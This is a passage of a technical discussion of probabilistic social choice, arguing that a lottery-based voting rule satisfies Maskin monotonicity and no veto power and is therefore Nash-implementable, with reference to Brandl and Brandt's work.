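Many people would also object to choosing an officeholder by lot, especially when the lottery gives three candidates similar chances. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a defender of the method who thought it perfectly fair but conceded that public opinion might first need to be "educated".

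If we ask only which candidates can win, the rule fails Maskin monotonicity as before, because a has a chance at the three-voter cycle but none after voter 2 changes bca to cba. The rule satisfies the condition if it is applied to lotteries and ballots contain no ties. As with virtual implementation, if a voter raises y past a candidate x whom the chosen lottery might elect, moving a little probability from x to y gives a lottery that has risen above the chosen one for that voter. Maskin monotonicity therefore applies only when no voter makes such a change. In that case the chosen lottery does at least as well against every candidate as before, so it is still the best.

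With at least three voters, the rule also satisfies no veto power, so by Maskin's theorem it is Nash-implementable. The same argument works for voters who maximise expected utility, so the rule can be implemented without the unusual preferences that Brandl and Brandt need to preserve independence.
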